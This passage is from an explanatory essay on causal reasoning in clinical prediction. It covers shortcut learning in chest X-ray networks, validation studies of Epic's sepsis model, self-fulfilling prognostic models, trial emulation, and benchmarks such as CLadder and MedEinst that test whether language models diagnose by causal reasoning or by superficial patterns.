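The COVID-19 pandemic produced a more extreme case. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) examined networks whose developers had taken the images of infected and uninfected patients from different sources. The networks relied on differences between the sources and were much less accurate at new hospitals. DeGrave et al. also warn that a test at a new hospital can miss a shortcut, because the same shortcut may work there too.

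Zech and colleagues give an example of a shortcut that could work everywhere. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube into the chest, so many X-rays labeled "collapsed lung" show a tube. A network that learned to look for tubes might score well at every hospital, but it could miss a collapsed lung in a patient who has just arrived in the emergency department and has no tube yet. Researchers could expose this error by testing the network only on X-rays taken before treatment, but not by testing it at more hospitals.

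### The Epic sepsis model

The same timing problem affected a sepsis model that is one of the most widely used prediction models in American hospitals. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, and patients do better if doctors treat it early. Epic Systems, which sells medical records software, released the model in 2018. It regularly recalculates every inpatient's risk of sepsis and can alert staff. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

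Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. A University of Michigan team tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays and found an AUC of 0.63 (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2021). The model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, although it raised an alarm for 18% of all patients. Only about one in eight of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

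In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, team member Karandeep Singh explains two flaws in the labels for Epic's sepsis model. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and set its onset at the time when a doctor intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict when doctors would recognize sepsis, and flagging a case they overlooked did not count as correct.

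Antibiotics were also among the model's features. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) measured how much the model depended on doctors having already acted. The study used 77,582 hospital stays, 3,766 of them with sepsis, and counted only predictions made before a certain point.

| Predictions counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
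|---|---|---|---|
| Whole hospital stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before any sign that doctors were testing for sepsis or treating it | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

By the last measure, the model was slightly worse than guessing. An earlier cutoff gives the model less data, which probably explains some of the drop. But in 85% of the stays with sepsis, doctors had begun testing or treatment before the patient met the criteria. In a news release quoted by Becker's Hospital Review, Jenna Wiens, the senior researcher, suggested that the data may encode "clinician suspicion that the patient has sepsis".

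An antibiotic order is good evidence of sepsis, so it made sense to include it in a model that estimates the probability of the disease. But the order was useless as a basis for warning the doctor who had just placed it, because that doctor already suspected sepsis. A causal graph with an arrow from the doctor's suspicion to the antibiotic order would have made this obvious, but so would checking which events came first.

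In response to the 2024 study, Epic's spokesperson said that several organizations had published evidence that the model benefits patients. A low AUC doesn't rule this out. In a randomized comparison at a Cleveland hospital, Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues (2022) found that emergency patients got antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours when the alarm was shown to doctors and pharmacists, and 3.0 hours when it wasn't. An alarm can speed up treatment even if the doctor already suspects sepsis.

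Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It uses a large set of decision trees, and hospitals can retrain it on their own patients. It is trained to predict Sepsis-3, a clinical definition based on organ damage and on tests and antibiotics for infection. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on more than 220,000 hospital visits at four health systems. The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. The new version's AUC still ranged from 0.80 to 0.90 when only predictions made before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis were counted.

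The second version of Epic's sepsis model is no more causal than the first. Its improvement suggests that the main problem was measurement, although Epic changed the label, the type of model and the training data together, so nobody can say how much each contributed. False alarms are still common. When Wong and colleagues set the threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 74% to 87% of the patients the model flagged did not have sepsis. The right threshold ranged from a score of 14 to 37 across health systems. In August 2025, more than 100 organizations were still using the first version.

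In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) found that the model depended more on doctors' behavior. They ran the second version on 198,494 visits without showing anyone its scores. Its AUC for Sepsis-3 was 0.89, but fell to 0.75 for predictions made before doctors first ordered a lactate test, a blood test they often use when they suspect sepsis. Doctors at Wong and colleagues' hospitals could see the alarms, which might have prompted them to order the cultures and antibiotics that count toward a Sepsis-3 diagnosis, making the model look more accurate. Wong and colleagues raise this possibility, but point out that the recorded rate of sepsis did not rise.

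The new label may also come so late that a model could predict it perfectly and still not warn doctors in time. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read vignettes based on eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics seven hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition.

### Predictions that make themselves true

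The sepsis alarm may have influenced its own labels. A prediction can also influence whether patients live, as in the earlier example of surgeons who stopped operating on frail patients. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, by Wouter van Amsterdam and colleagues, proves that a model that affects outcomes in this way can appear to perform better after its use has harmed patients.

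Suppose a hospital treats everyone with a certain cancer. Of 100 high-risk patients, 40 survive with treatment and 20 would survive without it. Of 100 low-risk patients, 80 survive with treatment. A model correctly predicts poor survival for the high-risk patients, so the hospital stops treating them to spare them the side effects.

| | High-risk survivors | Low-risk survivors | Total deaths | AUC |
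|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone treated | 40 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 80 | 0.71 |
| Only low-risk patients treated | 20 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 100 | 0.80 |

Under the new policy, twenty more patients die, yet the AUC rises from 0.71 to 0.80. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, with ties counting half. Under the old policy, two-thirds of survivors are low-risk and three-quarters of those who died are high-risk, so the model ranks 2/3 × 3/4 = 50% of pairs correctly. In another 42%, both patients are in the same risk group, so the AUC is 0.50 + 0.42/2 = 0.71. Under the new policy, 80% of survivors are low-risk and 80% of those who died are high-risk, so the model ranks 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of pairs correctly and ties on 32%, which gives 0.80.

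The reverse can happen too. If the hospital had previously treated nobody and used the model to start treating the high-risk group, 20 more patients would live, but the AUC would fall from 0.80 to 0.71. A hospital that monitored only the AUC might then withdraw a model that was saving lives.

Checking calibration, the match between predicted and actual rates, would reveal a change, because the model predicted 40% survival in the high-risk group and only 20% now survive. But a common response to poor calibration is to retrain the model on recent patients. The new model would accurately predict 20%, which would seem to justify withholding treatment. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, the model has made no difference to outcomes. Either nobody's treatment changed, or it changed only for patients whom the treatment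 doesn't affect.

Their proofs cover a simple case in which one yes-or-no feature separates the patients and the hospital previously treated either everyone or no one. They think the danger is realistic. Doctors already use a prognostic score for small cell lung cancer to avoid treating patients who seem unlikely to benefit. In a hypothetical example, a hospital reserves radiotherapy for patients with slow-growing tumors because those patients live longest, although fast-growing tumors respond better to radiation.

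This is a causal error like the one with asthma, and a more accurate prediction of survival under the old policy would not have prevented it. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a trial that randomly assigns doctors to work with or without the model, then compares their patients' outcomes. The Swedish mammography trial tested its program similarly, but randomized patients rather than doctors. Such a trial would detect the harm without a causal graph, but only after some patients had experienced it.

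### Do causal features carry over better?

The X-ray failures suggest a different use for causal knowledge. If a disease has the same direct causes everywhere, and they work in the same way, the probability of disease given those causes should also be the same everywhere. The relationship between hospital markings and disease can change from one hospital to another. A model that used only causal features might therefore be less accurate where it was developed but more reliable in new places.

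Nastl and Hardt (2024) tested this idea in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* They collected 16 prediction tasks from tabular data on health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each dataset covered several groups or settings, so they could train a model in some and test it in another. For each task, they used background knowledge to select the features that cause the outcome, then compared models that used only these features with models that used all the available features.

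The models with all the features were more accurate in every task, both where they were trained and in the new setting. The causal models lost at least as much accuracy in the new setting as the models with all the features. Methods designed to find stable causal relationships did no better than ordinary methods given the same causal features. Programs for causal discovery either failed to run or chose features that worked no better than the hand-picked ones. The results still held when the researchers allowed for mistakes in classifying the features.

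Suppose, for example, that a causal model using only smoking and age predicts a lung disease correctly in 70% of people at any hospital. Adding a blood marker that the disease produces raises accuracy to 90% at the hospital where the model was developed, but only to 80% at a new hospital with a different laboratory. The model with the marker loses ten points of accuracy at the new hospital but is still the better choice. The causal model would be better only if the laboratories differed so much that accuracy with the marker fell below 70%.

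The argument against using only causes is even stronger for diagnosis, because symptoms are effects of a disease. A program that used only the causes of pneumonia would have to ignore the patient's cough and X-ray. Causal theory does not imply that a program should do this. If pneumonia produces the same symptoms everywhere but is more common in some places, Pearl's tool for external validity would keep the rate of each symptom among people with pneumonia and change only the prevalence.

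Defenders of causal features could reply that the promised stability concerns worst-case performance, and that the settings in these 16 tasks may not have differed enough. The shift was larger in Zech and colleagues' experiment, where the network with the strongest hospital shortcut had an AUC of 0.641 in Indiana, compared with 0.732 for the one trained on balanced data. Richens and Everitt's theorem likewise applies to agents that cope with a large set of changes, not just the few that occur in a dataset.

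Another reply is that the guarantee requires data on all the relevant causes, and real datasets never include them all. This defends the theory, but it also implies that hospitals can't rely on the guarantee. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (2026) examines the related practical question of whether stable causal relationships help when data are limited.

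Nastl and Hardt's results are evidence against the idea that prediction models fail in new places mainly because they use non-causal features. But the results are not relevant to the asthma error, which would occur in the same hospital with the same patients as soon as someone changed the admission policy. Asthma affects the risk of dying from pneumonia, so a model restricted to causal features would still have included asthma.

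### Predicting the outcome of a stated treatment

To prevent the errors with asthma and cancer, developers have to predict the right quantity. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend prediction under intervention, which estimates a patient's outcome under a specified treatment. For the high-risk cancer patients, such a model would predict 40% survival with treatment and 20% without. A doctor who saw both figures would be unlikely to withdraw the treatment as futile.

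The cancer hospital's records could not supply the second figure because the hospital had treated everyone. The asthma records have nearly the same gap. To estimate both figures from ordinary records, researchers need enough patients of each kind who got each treatment, and must measure whatever influenced both the doctor's choice and the outcome. The first condition fails where doctors all agree on a treatment.

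In *Causal machine learning for predicting treatment outcomes*, Feuerriegel, Frauen and colleagues (2024) describe methods that use data from trials or ordinary records to estimate how a treatment's effect varies between patients. They warn that the estimates can be biased if the methods' assumptions are wrong.

A common step is to give more weight to patients whose treatment was unusual for their condition. In the earlier example of 1,000 hospital patients, doctors gave a drug to 80% of severe cases and 20% of mild ones. Each treated mild patient therefore counts five times, once for herself and four times for similar patients who did not get the drug. Each treated severe patient counts 1.25 times. The 10 deaths among treated mild patients become 50, and the 160 among treated severe patients become 200. The total is 250 deaths per 1,000 if everyone took the drug, or 25%, which matches the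 result from the back-door formula.

With two hundred features instead of one, a machine-learning program can estimate each patient's chance of treatment and chance of death. Many methods combine the two estimates, and with enough data the average treatment effect they produce is correct if either estimate is. Neither the weights nor the program can correct for a reason for treatment that nobody recorded.

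Better prediction does not necessarily produce a better estimate of a drug's effect. Suppose one doctor prescribes the drug far more often than her colleagues, for no medical reason. Knowing which doctor a patient saw helps a program predict who gets the drug. But these differences between doctors are almost random, and adjusting for them leaves the researcher more dependent on comparisons that hidden factors may distort. *Does Predictive Performance Translate to Causal Performance?* (Weckstein, Dahabreh and colleagues, 2026) examines this issue for tabular foundation models, which are networks trained in advance on many tables so that they can make predictions from a new one.

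### Checking the estimates against real trials

Researchers can check whether an average treatment effect estimated from ordinary records matches the result of a randomized trial, but they can rarely check the estimated effect on one patient.

The largest such check is RCT-DUPLICATE, a project led by Shirley Wang and Sebastian Schneeweiss at Harvard. The team tried to reproduce 32 drug trials using American insurance claims. To emulate a trial, as researchers call this, they selected patients who met its entry criteria and had just started one of the drugs, matched them on recorded characteristics, and compared their outcomes.

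In results published in 2023, the correlation between the emulated and actual effects was 0.82, where 1 is a perfect linear match. It was 0.93 for the 16 trials that the team could imitate closely and 0.53 for the other 16. The team divided the trials this way after seeing the results, so the contrast may be somewhat exaggerated. Even so, the results are good evidence that researchers can often estimate a drug's average effect from records if the records contain what the trial measured.

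The project used conventional statistical matching, so it tested the design and the assumptions rather than the newer machine-learning methods. It also tested only average effects, and an estimate could match a trial's average and still be wrong about which patients benefit, which a doctor needs to know when choosing between treatments. The comparison of HealthFormer with published trials has the same limitation.

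Heyard, Held and colleagues (2024) examined why some RCT-DUPLICATE emulations did not reproduce their trials' results, and found that three differences in design accounted for most of the variation. Some trials made patients stop a drug they were already taking, which doctors rarely do in ordinary practice. Some drugs took a long time to work, and ordinary patients often stopped taking them too soon. In other trials, treatment began in hospital, where insurance claims usually don't record individual drugs. The lack of these records would be a serious obstacle to emulating a trial of early antibiotics for sepsis.

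## Whether language models reason causally when they diagnose

Insurance claims may not show whether early antibiotics help patients with sepsis, but a language model's training text may describe trials that do. The model may still diagnose without using that knowledge, by recognizing combinations of symptoms that appeared many times in the text.

### How well they diagnose

In 2025 Microsoft tested MAI-DxO, a program that makes a language model act as a panel of doctors, on 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. The program started with a short summary of each patient, then asked questions and ordered tests, each of which had a price. With OpenAI's o3 as the underlying model, it correctly diagnosed up to 85.5% of cases. Doctors who tried the same task averaged 20%, but they could not consult colleagues, textbooks or the internet, as most doctors would in such difficult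 cases.

Google compared its own system, AMIE, with 20 primary care doctors in a randomized study. AMIE and the doctors used text messages to interview actors who played patients. AMIE's lists of possible diseases were more accurate than the doctors', though most doctors are not used to taking a patient's history by typing.

Peter Brodeur and co-authors compared OpenAI's o1 with two experienced doctors, using the records of fewer than 80 real patients from an emergency department in Boston. The model and the doctors made diagnoses from what each record contained at several stages of the visit. At triage, when staff knew least about the patient, o1 gave the right diagnosis or a very close one in about two-thirds of cases, and each doctor did so in about half. The gap narrowed as more results came in.

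Accuracy also depends heavily on what counts as a right answer. *Improving Clinical Diagnosis with Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reasoning* (You, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on three sets of cases. Using the paper's method, GPT-5 mini was marked correct for 93.6% of emergency patients with common abdominal conditions such as appendicitis, 66.0% of published case reports, which include many rare diseases, and only 26.7% of a second group of emergency patients. Many of the official diagnoses in the second group are as vague as "fever, unspecified", so a model could be marked wrong for naming the specific disease that the patient had. The low score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that these patients were so much harder to diagnose. MedGemma, a much smaller medical model, also reached 26.7% on this group after seeing five examples of the expected answers.

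A language model that correctly diagnoses angina in the 58-year-old woman with chest pain may have based the diagnosis on the fact that her pain comes on when she climbs stairs, or it may answer "angina" for most people her age with chest pain. Even if it used that decisive finding, it may be unable to predict whether a particular drug would relieve her pain. A program could name the disease and use the decisive finding with associations alone, if they were the right ones, but it could not predict the drug's effect that way. The ability to predict that effect therefore bears most directly on Pearl's argument.

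### CLadder

Researchers often test for causal reasoning with CLadder, a program released in 2023 that generates yes/no questions at all three levels of Pearl's hierarchy. It chooses a causal graph and some probabilities, turns them into a short story, and computes the answer by formal rules. *CRAwDAD* (Vamosi, 2026) gives an example in which talent and effort both help people get into elite institutions. Among those admitted, talent and effort have a correlation of −0.66, and the question is whether talent affects effort. The answer is no, because the correlation comes from looking only at people who were admitted, just as looking only at inpatients can make gallstones seem to protect against pneumonia.

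CLadder puts the causal graph in the question, along with whatever numbers the calculation needs. Pearl's inference engine requires these same inputs. His argument does not imply that a language model must fail when given them, so a model's score is not evidence for or against it. The test measures whether a model can apply causal assumptions supplied to it. A model that couldn't do this would be unreliable for predicting what a treatment will do.

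In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) used CLadder to generate 9,866 new questions and gave them to models released over several years. GPT-3.5 answered 55.5% correctly, not far above the 50% expected from guessing, and GPT-4 answered 71.0%. GPT-5.5 reached 94.7% when it could reason before answering.

The researchers doubt that this rise reflects better causal reasoning. They trained a random forest on superficial features of the questions, including the length of the text, the presence of words such as "increase" or "overall", and the first two probabilities mentioned. It had no information about causal graphs, yet it answered 86.8% of the questions correctly.

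| Type of question | Random forest | GPT-5.5, answering at once | GPT-5.5, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average effect of a treatment | 96.8% | 96.2% | 99.6% |
| Effect on those who took the treatment | 99.0% | 81.6% | 88.6% |
| Collider bias | 100% | 56.9% | 94.5% |
| Effect through an intermediate variable | 81.5% | 79.0% | 93.3% |
| Back-door adjustment (only 74 questions) | 62.2% | 82.4% | 92.4% |
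| Counterfactuals with fixed rules | 48.6% | 70.1% | 94.0% |
| All questions, including four other types | 86.8% | 81.4% | 94.7% |

The random forest could do so well because of how CLadder's questions are worded. Many questions about a treatment's average effect begin with two probabilities, and knowing which is larger is enough to answer correctly. In the earlier hospital example, a question might begin with the death rates among severe patients, 40% with the drug and 50% without. Comparing those numbers would lead to the correct conclusion that the drug reduces deaths, without adjusting for anything. The collider questions are even easier to answer without causal reasoning. The answer is always no when the question asks whether X affects Y, and always yes when it asks whether X does not affect Y. Vamosi's question about talent and effort is of this type, so a correct answer to it is very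 weak evidence of causal reasoning.

A language model could have learned these patterns from the many copies of CLadder's questions online. Clarke and colleagues showed that this is possible by training four open models on published CLadder questions. Before this training, the models scored between 52% and 64%. After 16,000 examples, all four scored above 94%, including one with only 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network).

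### Whether the best models use the shortcuts

Clarke and colleagues deleted parts of the questions to find out what the leading models rely on. Removing the causal graph, the opening statement about background conditions, or both lowered the accuracy of five models by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points, even though formal causal reasoning should have been impossible without the graph.

However, a model can often guess the graph. If a question gives separate death rates for severe and mild patients, severity fairly obviously matters, and a model can use the numbers to guess which adjustment the writer intended. A statistician given the same question without the graph would probably answer it correctly too. The small drop still shows that models rarely need the graph they are given to answer these questions.

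The researchers also deleted the probabilities. The models still scored 11 to 21 points above guessing, although they no longer had enough information to calculate the answers. Collider questions don't depend on the probabilities, but they make up only 4% of the total and would add about two points. General knowledge may account for some of the rest, since a model doesn't need the probabilities to answer a question about whether smoking causes lung cancer.

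In *Caliper*, Yu and Zhou (2026) measured how much models depend on that sort of knowledge by replacing variable names with symbols. "Smoking" became X₁ and "cancer" became X₂, and nothing else in the question changed. On intervention questions, the average accuracy of five small models fell from 61.8% to 54.2%. Nine much larger models lost 6.7 points on average. The small models lost most on stories with a well-known answer, such as those about vaccines, where the drop was 21 points. They lost nothing on questions about association, so the symbols had not simply made the text harder to read.

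Yu and Zhou made the models answer immediately with a single word, but models that reason first don't seem to have the same weakness. Clarke and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 several of CLadder's published question sets and let it reason. It scored 94.1% on stories with irrelevant or made-up variables and 95.2% on stories that contradict common sense, almost the same as on ordinary ones. It also did equally well on two sets that use the same stories but with effects in opposite directions. A model that had only memorized the usual direction for each story should have failed on one of the two sets.

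The strongest evidence against the shortcut explanation is in Clarke and colleagues' own results for counterfactual questions with fixed rules. Like Pearl's puzzle of the captain and the two riflemen, these questions state how each event follows from its causes, then ask what would have happened if one cause had been different. The random forest got 48.6% of them right, no better than chance, while GPT-5.5 got 94.0% when it reasoned before answering. The questions may contain subtler patterns that the random forest's features didn't capture, but nobody has identified any that would produce GPT-5.5's score.

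Some of the apparent fragility may also come from making models answer without reasoning first. Clarke and colleagues found a question that GPT-5.2 always answered correctly until they deleted "hard" from "hard-working", after which it was almost always wrong. On a nearly identical question with different variables, it was right only 8% of the time. Both questions ask for an overall probability, which takes a little arithmetic. GPT-5.2 got 75% of such questions right when it answered immediately and 99% when it reasoned first.

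Debate can also help. Vamosi had two open models with 32 billion parameters debate CLadder questions whenever their answers differed. The accuracy of the better model, Qwen3, rose from 71.5% to 80.4% on counterfactual questions and from 84.2% to 89.4% overall. The improvement may not be due to better causal arguments, because almost any way of combining answers from two models that make different mistakes can increase accuracy.

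### Conflicting results on CounterBench

If a model has learned to reason about causes, it should also do well on similar questions from another source. Clarke and colleagues therefore tested models on CounterBench, a set of 1,200 yes/no counterfactual questions about abstract variables. Every commercial model scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, and the researchers concluded that success on CLadder does not generalize.

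But *The Illusion of What If* (Wang, Du and colleagues, August 2026) had reported much higher scores on CounterBench. GPT-5.5 scored 83.6%, compared with 51.9% without reasoning and 50.3% with it in Clarke and colleagues' test. Five other leading models scored between 76.7% and 85.7%.

Clarke and colleagues asked for one-word answers, which may explain the low scores for models that could not reason first but doesn't easily explain why GPT-5.5 did no better when it could. Their results also put GPT-3.5 level with models released several years later, which is a reason to suspect the procedure before the models. The labels should be checked too, because if a question says only that A causes B, B might still occur without A through some other cause. A yes/no label has to assume whether such a cause exists, and a careful model could lose points by not making the same assumption.

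The CounterBench results are also evidence against the idea that the leading models learned CLadder's patterns. When Clarke and colleagues trained open models on CLadder questions, the models' scores on CounterBench rose from about 50% to between 59% and 72%. The random forest scored 79.1%. If GPT-5.5 had learned the same patterns, it should have benefited similarly. The random forest's score also shows that superficial features predict many of CounterBench's answers, so the higher scores that Wang, Du and colleagues found are not clear evidence of reasoning either.

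Guessing also gets half of yes/no questions right. Wang, Du and colleagues therefore wrote 220 open-ended questions, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never caught on, and had GPT-5.4 grade the explanations. GPT-5.5 scored highest, with 64.6 out of 100. Half of the grade depends on whether an answer clearly states each causal link it relies on, not on whether the link exists. A fluent explanation of a disease could earn that half and still be medically false.

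### Changing the decisive finding

Clinical cases can test whether a model uses the finding that should settle a diagnosis. Suppose a young woman arrives with breathlessness, a racing heart and a fear of dying. These symptoms fit a panic attack, especially if her fingers are tingling. If she has a swollen calf instead, a doctor should suspect a blood clot that has traveled to her lungs.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *MedEinst*, built 5,383 pairs of cases in this way, covering 49 diseases. They started from DDXPlus, a large collection of computer-generated patients. To make each control case, they had a language model turn a patient's list of findings into a story told by the patient. To make the matching trap case, they had a language model replace the findings that pointed to the original disease with ones that pointed to a competing disease, leaving the rest of the story unchanged.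 Four doctors checked 1,500 of the pairs and judged 96.1% of them valid.

The bias trap rate is how often a model that diagnoses a control case correctly repeats that diagnosis in the paired trap case, where it is wrong. For every 100 pairs, GPT-5 diagnosed about 54 control cases correctly. In the 54 paired trap cases, it repeated the original diagnosis 28 times, gave the correct new one 16 times, and named a third disease 10 times. Its bias trap rate was therefore 28/54, or about 52%.

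| Model | Control case correct | Both cases correct | Bias trap rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.3% | 15.8% | 51.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.6% | 11.0% | 60.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.1% | 12.4% | 43.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 42.2% | 11.3% | 46.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 40.3% | 11.9% | 43.5% |
| MedGemma 27B (medical) | 40.9% | 11.7% | 53.9% |
| Baichuan-M2-32B (medical) | 45.0% | 7.2% | 66.1% |
| Lingshu-7B (medical) | 14.9% | 3.2% | 36.7% |

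Chen and colleagues deliberately chose hard control cases, so the scores on them look poor beside those for published cases. They kept only patients for whom the probabilities of the true disease and its closest alternative differed by less than half a percentage point. Even a program given the exact probabilities would get only about half of the control cases right.

The same program, with accurate associations and no idea of causes, should do much better on the trap cases, because the new findings break the tie. The models did worse, so their failure is at the level of association. They did not estimate P(disease | findings) correctly when the findings changed. In Pearl's terms, each trap case is simply another patient with different findings, although MedEinst describes its cases as counterfactual.

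Chen and colleagues summarize their results as "Stronger Priors, Stronger Blindness", meaning that better models hold on more firmly to their first impressions. The results only partly support this. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-32B each got the trap case right in about 29% of the pairs whose control case they had diagnosed correctly. GPT-5 had a higher bias trap rate than the other two because more of its mistakes were the original diagnosis rather than a third disease. Lingshu-7B had the lowest bias trap rate in the table, but it rarely got both cases right.

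The models may also be better at checking a diagnosis than at finding one. Before a pair could enter the test, at least two of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 had to agree that the trap case pointed to the new disease. So at least one of GPT-5 and Gemini approved each trap case, yet both fell for more than half of the traps when they had to make the diagnosis themselves. In more than 35% of GPT-5's errors, its reasoning never mentioned the decisive finding.

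The main comparison includes no doctors, so it doesn't show whether people would make the same mistakes less often. All the models date from 2025, and later models may do better.

Chen and colleagues' remedy, ECR-Agent, adds a checking procedure to Qwen3-32B. For each candidate disease, the program looks up findings that would distinguish it from the others, then subtracts points if expected findings are missing. This raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy on the control cases from 40.3% to 55.5% and lowered its bias trap rate from 43.5% to 38.3%. When the program could also draw on experience from solved cases, accuracy rose to 69.5% and the bias trap rate fell to 33.8%. Those cases came from the same source as the test, so the second improvement may partly reflect familiarity with what DDXPlus patients look like, as with training on CLadder.

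The procedure's steps are named after Pearl's three levels, but they don't match his definitions. The "intervention" step is a search of the medical literature for more evidence. The "counterfactual" step is to work out which findings a patient with the disease should have, which depends on P(findings | disease), another association. The procedure seems to help because it makes the model examine the evidence for each disease.

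### Editing a case to test a diagnosis

You et al. built a similar check into the method behind GPT-5 mini's results. One copy of the language model chooses which medical specialties a case needs, and other copies act as the specialists. Each specialist edits the case, for instance by deleting a symptom, and measures how much the model's confidence in a diagnosis changes, which the researchers call the Counterfactual Probability Gap. The specialists use this measure to challenge each other's diagnoses, and another copy makes the final decision.

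The method had the highest average accuracy for all seven models, ahead of three other systems in which copies of a model exchange messages. Llama-3.1-8B gained 13.2 points over ordinary step-by-step reasoning, while a small medical model called m1 gained 2.2. Two doctors also found fewer factual errors in the method's reasoning, but both are co-authors of the paper.

The Counterfactual Probability Gap measures how much a diagnosis depends on a finding, not what causes the finding. In both of the earlier models of infection, inflammation and fever, deleting "fever" from a patient's record should lower the probability of infection from 0.82 to 0.5, so a program with the causal arrows backward would get the same gap.

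*Beyond Accuracy* (Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi, 2026) required models to find the decisive change themselves. It gave six models 150 questions from a medical exam dataset. After answering each question, a model had to make the smallest realistic change to the case that would make a different, specified answer correct, and then answer the revised question. In one success, the original question asked for the dose of a blood thinner for a 50 kg patient. The dose was 60 × 50 × 0.5 = 1,500 units, and the target answer was 3,000. MedGemma 27B doubled the patient's weight to 100 kg.

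Only 228 of the 900 attempts (25.3%) succeeded. MedGemma 27B had the best results, with 87.1% of the exam questions right and 63.3% of the changes valid. A version of DeepSeek-R1 got 81.6% of the exam questions right, but only 10.0% of its changes were valid. More than half of the failures were realistic changes that left the answer the same. For example, GPT-4o mini had to alter a case of inflamed bowel so that a different biopsy finding would be the most typical, but it changed the patient from a man to a woman, which did not affect the answer.

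Some of these tasks may have been unfair, because the target was always the first option that differed from the model's original answer, whether or not a small change could make it correct. In the bowel case, several of the symptoms and scan results would probably have had to change. But MedGemma succeeded on nearly two-thirds of the same questions, so impossible targets can't explain DeepSeek's 10% success rate. More seriously, no doctor checked the results. GPT-4o mini, one of the tested models, judged the plausibility of most of the changes.

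A model that uses the right evidence should also ignore irrelevant details. Purkayastha and colleagues added a sentence stating the patient's age, sex and race to the start of each question, and 20.3% of the answers changed. That figure probably exaggerates the problem, because the models' settings allowed some random variation and a few answers would have changed anyway. The added sentence could also make the case incoherent, as in one revised question that began "A 45-year-old white male presents with a 25-year-old woman".

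### Predicting the effect of treatment

Editing a patient's record is different from treating the patient. In the same example, a record that says "no fever" puts the chance of infection at 0.18, whether infection causes fever or fever causes infection. With a drug that kept everyone's fever down, the chance would be 0.5 if infection causes fever, but 0.18 if fever causes infection. A question about the effect of lowering the fever can therefore reveal whether a model has the causal direction right, while MedEinst's trap cases and the Counterfactual Probability Gap can't.

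A language model could answer questions about familiar treatments by repeating what it has read, so a harder test would describe an invented disease and a ward with an unusual policy. Suppose patients with the disease die less often than others, and the case notes mention in passing that doctors send them straight to intensive care. The model has to choose whom to send home. If it followed the association, it would choose these patients, repeating the mistake with asthma and pneumonia. To reason causally, it would have to account for their risk without intensive care.

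Success on many such cases would count against the view that language models are causal parrots, because nobody could have written down the answers in advance. It would not contradict the Causal Hierarchy Theorem, because the notes would supply the causal information. GPT-5.5's results on CLadder suggest that a recent model could solve the problem if the question stated the policy plainly. MedEinst gives more reason to doubt that a model could solve it from a long case history, where it would have to notice that one sentence about intensive care matters.

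Researchers could also use real drugs whose trial results came out after a model's training ended. They would give the model hospital records on the drug, ask it to estimate the drug's effect, and compare the answer with the trial result. If the model did well, it would have to be using general medical knowledge to judge which patients doctors had chosen to treat, and Pearl's claim that language models only mix other people's causal models into a "salad" would look much weaker. If it reported the raw difference between treated and untreated patients, it would be making the mistake Pearl described in 2018, despite its training. Researchers would need to repeat the test with many drugs, because a model could often get close to the truth by assuming that every new drug works slightly less well than its makers hope.
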